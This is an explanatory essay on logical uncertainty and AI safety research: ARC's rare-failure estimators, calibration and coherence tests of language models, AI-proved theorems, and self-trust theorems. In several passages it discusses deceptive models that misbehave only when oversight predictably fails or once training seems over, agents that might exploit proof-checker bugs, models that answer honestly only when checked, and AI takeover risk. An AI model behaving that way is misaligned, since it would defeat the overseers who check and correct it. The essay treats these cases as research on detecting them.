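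The usual way to estimate how often a network misbehaves is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. If it misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly show no failures, just as they would for a network that never misbehaves. Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has tried to work out the probability of misbehaviour from the network's weights.

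### Independent until someone shows otherwise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians guess at things they can't prove. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, in which x and x + 2 are both prime. Roughly one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but someone who knows of no connection between the two can multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That count grows without limit as N increases, so there are probably infinitely many twin primes.

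The presumption of independence is the rule of treating two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows that they are related. Such arguments are common. For example, suppose we estimate how many primes x have x + 2 also prime by treating the primality of the two numbers as independent. Every prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, until we notice that one of the two numbers must be even.

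The method's probabilities don't include the risk of such a revision. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the method gives a 100% chance that solutions in positive whole numbers exist, but none do. This is because of an algebraic identity that ties large solutions to smaller ones, and that identity is much harder to spot than the fact that every second number is even.

### A formula with 80 clauses

Suppose a formula has 20 variables, each true or false, and 80 clauses. Each clause contains three different variables, any of which may be negated, as in "a or b or not c". How many of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting the variables make every clause true?

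A clause fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, an assignment satisfies all 80 with probability (7/8)⁸⁰, or about 0.000023. Multiplying by 2²⁰ gives about 24 satisfying assignments.

For clauses drawn at random, 24 is the correct average over many formulas. For any one formula it is a guess, because the clauses share variables. Suppose we learn that two of the clauses are "a or b or c" and "a or b or not c". The original estimate is based on both holding with probability 49/64, or 76.6%. But no assignment can violate both, so both hold with probability 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 75%, and the estimate drops from 24.1 to 23.6. If the two clauses were instead "a or b or c" and "a or b or d", they would tend to fail together, so both would hold with probability 13/16 and the estimate would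 rise to 25.5.

Some patterns in the clauses greatly change the count. If eight of the clauses use the same three variables with every possible combination of negations, every assignment violates one of them, so the count is zero. If all 80 clauses contain *a*, every assignment that makes *a* true satisfies the formula, so the count is at least 524,288. A random formula almost never has such a pattern, but a trained network's weights are not random, because training selected them for what they do.

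A computer can check a million assignments directly, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ assignments, so an estimate would be much more useful. Researchers have long used heuristic methods on random formulas, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, but have rarely tried to formalise the rules behind such arguments.

### What a good estimator would have to do

Christiano and his co-authors define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which establishes nothing until it is given a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it as people add arguments.

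They list six conditions for a good estimator. Its estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, it should never estimate less than zero. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. When no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product should be the product of its estimates.

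Simple rules easily break these conditions. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. An estimator that picks the midpoint of the range it can prove will give each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true. A more sophisticated design takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

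They deliberately didn't require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the estimate has become less accurate. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, as Demski's troll did with true proofs.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes two further conditions. An estimator's prediction of the estimate it would give after receiving more arguments should equal its current estimate. Roughly, it should also estimate that its errors cannot be predicted from its other estimates.

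A logical inductor wouldn't do this job, because it would learn to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes only after many of them had given accurate predictions.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) tried the idea on real networks in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They give several reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A system may handle far more inputs in use than in training, and a change of circumstances or an attacker can make rare inputs common. A deceptive system might also look for signs that training is over and misbehave only then.

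The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks the next one from a vocabulary of 48,262. The inputs came from eight random sources, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments and pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token.

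To get the right answers, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source. They then chose 256 tokens that the model output between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so a given token would usually not appear in ordinary sampling.

Two of the four methods searched for inputs that produce the token. They drew inputs from an altered source that favours such inputs, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered source makes an input 1,000 times more common, each time it appears counts as a thousandth of an appearance. One of these methods adjusted each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it exploit combinations of tokens.

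The remaining two methods extrapolated from the model's internal state. The more sophisticated one split the final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent, so that any first part could be combined with any second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

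All four methods beat ordinary sampling, though the bell-curve method barely did. Wu and Hilton represented ordinary sampling by the best single guess for all tokens. Both search methods beat the method based on independence. Adjusting positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

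Wu and Hilton remained interested in the approach that performed worse, because searching for bad inputs, as testers already do, fails when those inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but you can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random.

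The presumption can also fail here, since uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the independence method can be biased when the internal states don't follow a bell curve. The task was also artificially easy in that it involved a single token, which a developer could block, whereas the behaviour people fear involves long chains of text or action.

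### Does every surprise have an explanation?

ARC's approach assumes that when an estimate is badly wrong, somebody could in principle give an argument that corrects it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

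The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. In a circuit with 30 bits in and 30 bits out, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random output ends in ten zeros once in 1,024 times, so one would expect about 1,024 of those inputs to give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none of them do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

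The conjecture generalises this to circuits with 3n bits and inputs and outputs ending in n zeros. It holds that there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, none does. ("Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

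If the 99% were 100%, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The 99% version lets the program accept some circuits that lack the property but look as if they might have it. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out pure luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of them would refute the original.

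ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture were refuted. A proof would be of limited help because it would show only that the advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

### Trying to beat sampling

Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* explains that the team then moved from language models to simpler networks with random weights. It also adopted a more measurable goal. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that for any kind of network there is an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, if it is given a suitable explanation about as long as the list of weights. The explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network, as long as the estimator can use it.

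The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Suppose there is a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its figure for those 100 inputs only, and leave the average near 0 until there was a reason to expect the same of the others. This would be unreasonable for most purposes, but it avoids assuming that a network's behaviour in tests is typical, an assumption that a deceptive network exploits.

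If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who understood this structure could estimate that probability from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that matched sampling for several problems with random components. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) includes the problem of counting satisfying assignments for random formulas with three-literal clauses, like the one above.

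The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output without running it on any input. They describe the inputs by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and correlations, then measures finer departures from a bell curve. They then calculate how each layer changes those statistics, dropping the finest ones to save time.

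For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, they prove that this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial nonlinear functions, but the main experiments used the more common ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked the finest statistics. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the existing code spends most of its running time on other overheads.

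The result most relevant to safety concerns rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than always guessing zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) argues that equally good estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch deception during training. Developers could also train a network to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in any sample. In a small trial, Wilson Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another using only such estimates, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

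### What the Alignment Project asks for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped fund this work through its Alignment Project, which also invites other researchers to work on the problem. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* explains that the problem matters because an AI trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. It asks for new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmarks, and for ways to extend their results to finding contexts in which a model would act maliciously.

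The call covers two other approaches. One is the "scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would keep explicit probabilities for statements in ordinary language, so that people could ask what it believes instead of what a person would say. AISI asks what language the AI's prior should use and how to keep its hypotheses consistent with one another. The other is to make an AI's written reasoning more formal and so easier to check. For this approach, AISI asks for mathematical frameworks that support sound reasoning "under logical uncertainty and logical non-omniscience".

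### Trained networks are much harder

ARC's strongest results are all about networks with random weights, but the networks people deploy are trained. The cumulant method works because the statistics it drops are usually small, and training can make them matter. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, while leading language models have billions or trillions.

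ARC's answer is to automate the search for explanations. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that the kind of optimisation that finds a good network can also find a good explanation of it. If finding the explanation cost as much as training, the total cost would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than running it would. A trained network could in theory be just as hard to analyse. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, therefore proposes building the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on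 simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

No general estimator yet meets all the conditions set in 2022. ARC now tests estimators against sampling on one class of problems at a time, which makes progress easier to measure but leaves the original question open. One reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* was not convinced that any results justified basing such an ambitious plan on heuristic arguments.

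Another difficulty is that nobody can write down a formula for real inputs, such as what people will ask a chatbot. Winer would learn about these inputs by ordinary sampling. Training may have shaped the network to look good to its overseers, but ordinary users don't choose their questions to fool those overseers, so sampling the questions is reasonable. It is less reasonable for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause trouble.

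Even a perfect estimator would estimate only the quantity its users specified. Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that its output would never be that a model is trying to take over. Users could ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. But if the model could fool the investigators, the probability would stay low. Christiano thinks that getting reliable answers to questions like this would solve most, but not all, of the problem.

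He describes the programme as a bet that every computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and a second bet that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks there is a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

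## From 2022: What trained models do with unproved claims and predictions of themselves

The sceptics predicted that trained systems would learn to reason well under logical uncertainty without anyone working out a theory of it, and Dewey expected them to pick up much of the skill from people. Since 2022 researchers have been able to test this on language models. These models learn how to treat unproved claims from human text and from reward, not from programmed rules for assigning probabilities.

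By late 2026 the best models had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But the model tested most thoroughly on open problems was very bad at predicting which of those problems it could solve.

### Theorems without a theory

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026. Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI system had solved another of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which smooth motion breaks down. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents took about 88 hours and a second model took 17 more to write the proof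 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In November OpenAI's models also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a proposed limit on how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that there were major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

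These results strongly support the sceptics on capability. Searching for a proof is reasoning under logical uncertainty, because the searcher has to guess which unproved steps are true and which routes are worth hours of work. Trained systems now do this well enough to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations. But a human did some of the guessing behind the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

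A search can also succeed without accurate probabilities. Suppose a system assigns each attempt a 60% chance of success when the real chance is 1%. If it makes 500 independent attempts, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will succeed, and a proof checker will identify any that do.

Mathematicians accept the Riemann proof because of this kind of checking. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

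The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory, and Gödel's theorem implies that some assumption of this kind is needed.

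Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the two, says people wanted them because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

The arrangement closely resembles Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 design, which pairs an untrusted suggester with a simple verifier. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes that she believes the Hirsch result because it has a Lean certificate, though she hasn't looked at the proof. A certificate is a good reason to believe a theorem, but an AI company that asks a model whether its planned successor will be safe can't expect to get one.

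A certificate also covers only the statement as written. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.)

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, looked for such gaps in ordinary mathematics. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Two stronger models then tried whatever remained unsolved. Each model could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Together they proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a median cost between 41 cents and $1.71 per attempt, depending on the model. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then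 reviewed it, and 84% passed. No human experts checked the answers, and a copy may well miss the same errors as the original.

Some counterexamples were cases that the people who posed the conjecture had almost certainly meant to exclude, such as a network with a single point. The model labelled that one a "literal counterexample", and several others came with suggestions for amending the conjecture. So the models could often identify what was probably meant, but they still answered the question as written.

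### Guessing what it can prove

Mathematicians don't always bet sensibly on conjectures, or bet at all, though sceptics have them in mind when they say that a system can learn to do so. Huiberts recalls that before November some researchers expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, while most would not have bet either way. For about 30 years computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that any algorithm that can always tell whether a formula like the one with 80 clauses has a satisfying assignment must have a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models had disproved the hypothesis, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

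Early evidence on language models was encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions on many subjects and compared the probability the models assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. Their largest models were well calibrated, though the results depended on the question format and improved when the models first saw a few worked examples. But the questions had known answers, and the models only had to choose from a short list.

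Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues ran a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to list only conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September, using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself.

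Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that had already been solved, two of them by the model itself, and five that were badly stated in the list. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, but its own probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
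| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

If the stated chances had been right and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would have been about one in 10²⁴. The outcomes weren't fully independent, since similar methods solved some problems, but that can't explain a gap this large.

The Brier score measures such errors by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10% every time about 0.09.

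The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful than its percentages. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a chance of at least 75%, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time should therefore start at the top of the model's list but not trust the percentages.

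A calibrated forecaster who says 60% is right about 60% of the time, even on questions chosen because the forecast was high, so the fact that the model picked the problems itself doesn't excuse its overconfidence. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem to a simpler one for a full proof. It reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

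Users could correct for this by dividing the stated chances by six, which would have made the average right. By Manheim's test, people can build on an error of known size. But they know this factor only for one model in one branch of mathematics, and they found it only because the attempts succeeded or failed within three weeks.

The study tested the model's predictions of its own success, which differ from beliefs about mathematics. A person can be 95% sure that a conjecture is true and nearly certain that they will never prove it. An embedded agent needs both kinds of judgment, and predicting its own success requires it to predict thoughts it has not yet had.

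Models also overestimate themselves outside mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its ability to complete tasks, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. After failures, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, but others did not.

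Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. In decision theory terms, the models handled expected utility reasonably well but used inaccurate probabilities. Standard theory doesn't cover how to assign probabilities when the uncertainty is logical.

Other researchers have asked whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not get by observing it. *Looking Inward* (2024) concluded that language models can learn about themselves by introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence of introspection about knowledge of grammar. It notes that earlier work had found strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). It also warns that if a model predicts its own outputs better than it predicts another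 model's, the reason may be some other difference between the two models rather than inside knowledge.

This distinction matters for an agent that has to trust its later self. If a model predicts its own behaviour no better than an outside observer with the same data, its prediction that it will behave well gives its developers no information they couldn't get by testing it.

### Testing beliefs that nobody can check

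Even a much better calibration record than these would not answer the 2014 argument for a theory. Researchers can measure calibration only on questions whose answers they eventually learn. The record is evidence about other questions only if the model reasons about both kinds in the same way, and there is some reason to doubt this. Training by reward has much less influence on answers that graders cannot check. A model that was trying to mislead people could also answer accurately whenever they could check, like the hostile hypotheses in Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's method.

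Forecasts can be tested for consistency even when nobody knows the outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that the candidate will not, at least one number is wrong whoever wins. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models about logically related events in separate queries and counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as the 50% and 60% in this example.

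OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed consistency checks on 58% of pairs that combined a question from a forecasting site with its negation, and on 27% of pairs in which one event implied the other. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, though this may be partly because better models are better at both.

Paleka and colleagues' test is a Dutch book, but it avoids Eells's objection to the Dutch book against the pi ticket, in which the bookmaker won by knowing a digit that the customer could not calculate. The bettor in this test uses only relationships that the model could work out quickly, so even a limited reasoner has no excuse for losing.

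In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied a stricter version of this test to 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked about 14 overlapping ranges, each in a separate session, so that they could calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities.

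In one case a model gave a 40% probability to a return between minus one and zero standard deviations, 38.33% to one between zero and plus one, and 81.67% to one between minus one and plus one. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. If each ticket pays a dollar and is priced at the model's probability, a bettor who buys one ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range gains about 3.3 cents whatever happens.

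A bettor can increase any such profit without limit by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against AI agents, therefore treats incoherence as a yes-or-no matter. Andrews and Sarkar instead cap the total stake, which lets them compare models. The bettor's guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025. Against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, it averaged 20 cents. The newer and more capable models fell in between. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models were usually also more accurate.

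Andrews and Sarkar then changed the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence rose when they added questions linking two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks also raised it, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most harmful remarks came from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Across all five runs, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence.

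Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the incoherence. The model could evidently give consistent probabilities when it was shown the related questions together, but it didn't take them into account unprompted. A real agent forms its beliefs at different times and for different purposes, without being given a list of related questions.

Consistency checks can expose bad reasoning even where nobody knows the answer, but passing them doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Paleka and colleagues also tried asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers to make them more consistent. The model improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably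 on other checks or in accuracy.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to applying logical induction to trained models. Garrabrant and colleagues limited their traders' computing time, whereas Dragonevskiy limits how many related claims a trader can bet on at once. With a limit of two, a trader can exploit inconsistent beliefs about a claim and its negation. With three, it can also exploit someone who accepts A, accepts that A implies B, and doubts B. Some limit is necessary because checking a large set of beliefs for full coherence is NP-complete, so almost certainly no efficient method can always do it.

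Dragonevskiy also proves that learning to predict text can make a model incoherent no matter how much data it has. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and write formally 60% of the time, while the other half deny it and write formally 40% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is casual. A bettor can then buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model for 40 cents, sell it back for 60, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

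Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so the model's use of it is consistent with its training data. But users choose their own style, and that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The theorem covers only training on text prediction. Developers now also train models extensively with rewards, which could remove the problem or create others.

Dragonevskiy trained models with up to seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, to avoid losing money to such a trader. Guaranteed losses on claims and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the models settled on uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this. The largest model, though, had near-zero incoherence while being almost completely confident on most questions, which a developer who looked only at the coherence score would have taken for success.

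### Choices that depend on a predictor or a copy

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box contains a small sum, and a predictor puts a large prize in the first only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the first. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about such problems.

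Some of the questions test capability, and decision theorists should agree on the answers whatever theory they hold. One asks whether a person about to play a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. Other questions test attitude, for example by asking what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself that cannot see one's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory.

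*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses these questions to measure how similar two models are by counting how often they choose the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is the better choice if the other player makes the same move more than 75% of the time. But two models that agree on 90% of questions about decision theory won't necessarily make the same move in 90% of games. To use the 90% agreement to estimate how often their moves will match, a model has to judge how much the other's choice depends on the same reasoning as its own. Yudkowsky could not answer that question in 2009 for computations that only partly resemble each other. A model that cooperated with anything described as similar would do well among honest copies,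 but an opponent could exploit it by faking the resemblance.

A model's answers on a questionnaire may also differ from what it does as an agent with something at stake. Developers can correct mistakes on the capability questions because those have right answers, but the attitude questions have no agreed answers. Developers who don't choose a decision theory to train for will get whichever one their data and rewards produce.

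## From 2025: Proofs that a probabilistic agent would keep its own design

Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor that reasons as it does. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong found that Löb's theorem no longer holds when an agent has high confidence in a sentence instead of a proof of it.

An agent that can reason about its own probabilities can prove that it gives the false sentence 1 + 1 = 3 less than a 90% chance. It can therefore prove "if I give this sentence at least a 90% chance, it is true", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for 90% confidence, the agent would also have to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, which it can't. Löb's own argument fails because it requires the agent to know its probabilities exactly, and the agent in Christiano et al.'s 2013 system does not.

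This removes a reason for an agent to distrust its successors, but it doesn't show that any agent would trust them. Demski eventually lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks maximising expected value describes agents better than proving each action safe. He also thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough without the suspicious-looking devices that proof-based agents need. He still expects arguments like Löb's to help explain cooperation, as they do for FairBots. Others have continued to work with proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to the problem of a program that accepts only provably safe successors.

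*Understanding Trust* contains the first published theorems for agents that use UDT. Demski and colleagues drafted the paper in 2024, released it in March 2025, and describe its results as mathematical sketches.

### Trust between two moments

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, one for each decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if, in an agent that has them, earlier moments trust later ones.

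The definition also applies between people and machines. People can trust an AI if they would have no reason to wish it had decided differently. An AI that trusts its operators has no reason to interfere when they change it or switch it off.

The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, Dai's 2010 version of updateless decision theory, which picks the best policy for all observations together. Some actions are self-modifications, such as a robot resoldering its own circuits today so that it will press a different button tomorrow. Every such action has a sham version, in which the robot moves the soldering iron in a way that looks the same to observers but leaves its circuits unchanged.

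1. Take any policy that includes self-modification. Replace each modification with its sham version, and write the behaviour it would have forced directly into the policy. The new policy never modifies the agent, but it looks the same from outside.
2. Assume that the world is fair, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on outward behaviour. The two policies then have the same expected utility.
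3. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent alone, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Any such theorem needs some fairness assumption, because it would fail in a world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++. Real environments aren't perfectly fair, however. An AI that could rewrite itself to do the same things with half the electricity would have a reason to do so, as would an AI whose developers read its internal reasoning and restrict it because of what they find. The theorem also allows indifference, so an agent might rewrite itself even if it saw nothing to gain.

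Demski and colleagues' more basic complaint about their own result is that it doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle. UDT 1.1 settles every response in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a choice of its own that it can't foresee. No powerful agent could work like this. With two actions and 300 possible observations, it would have to compare about 10⁹⁰ policies, so a real agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

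### Two buttons

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses one response at a time and is uncertain how it would respond to other observations. This is more realistic, but the agent's responses to different observations can conflict.

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

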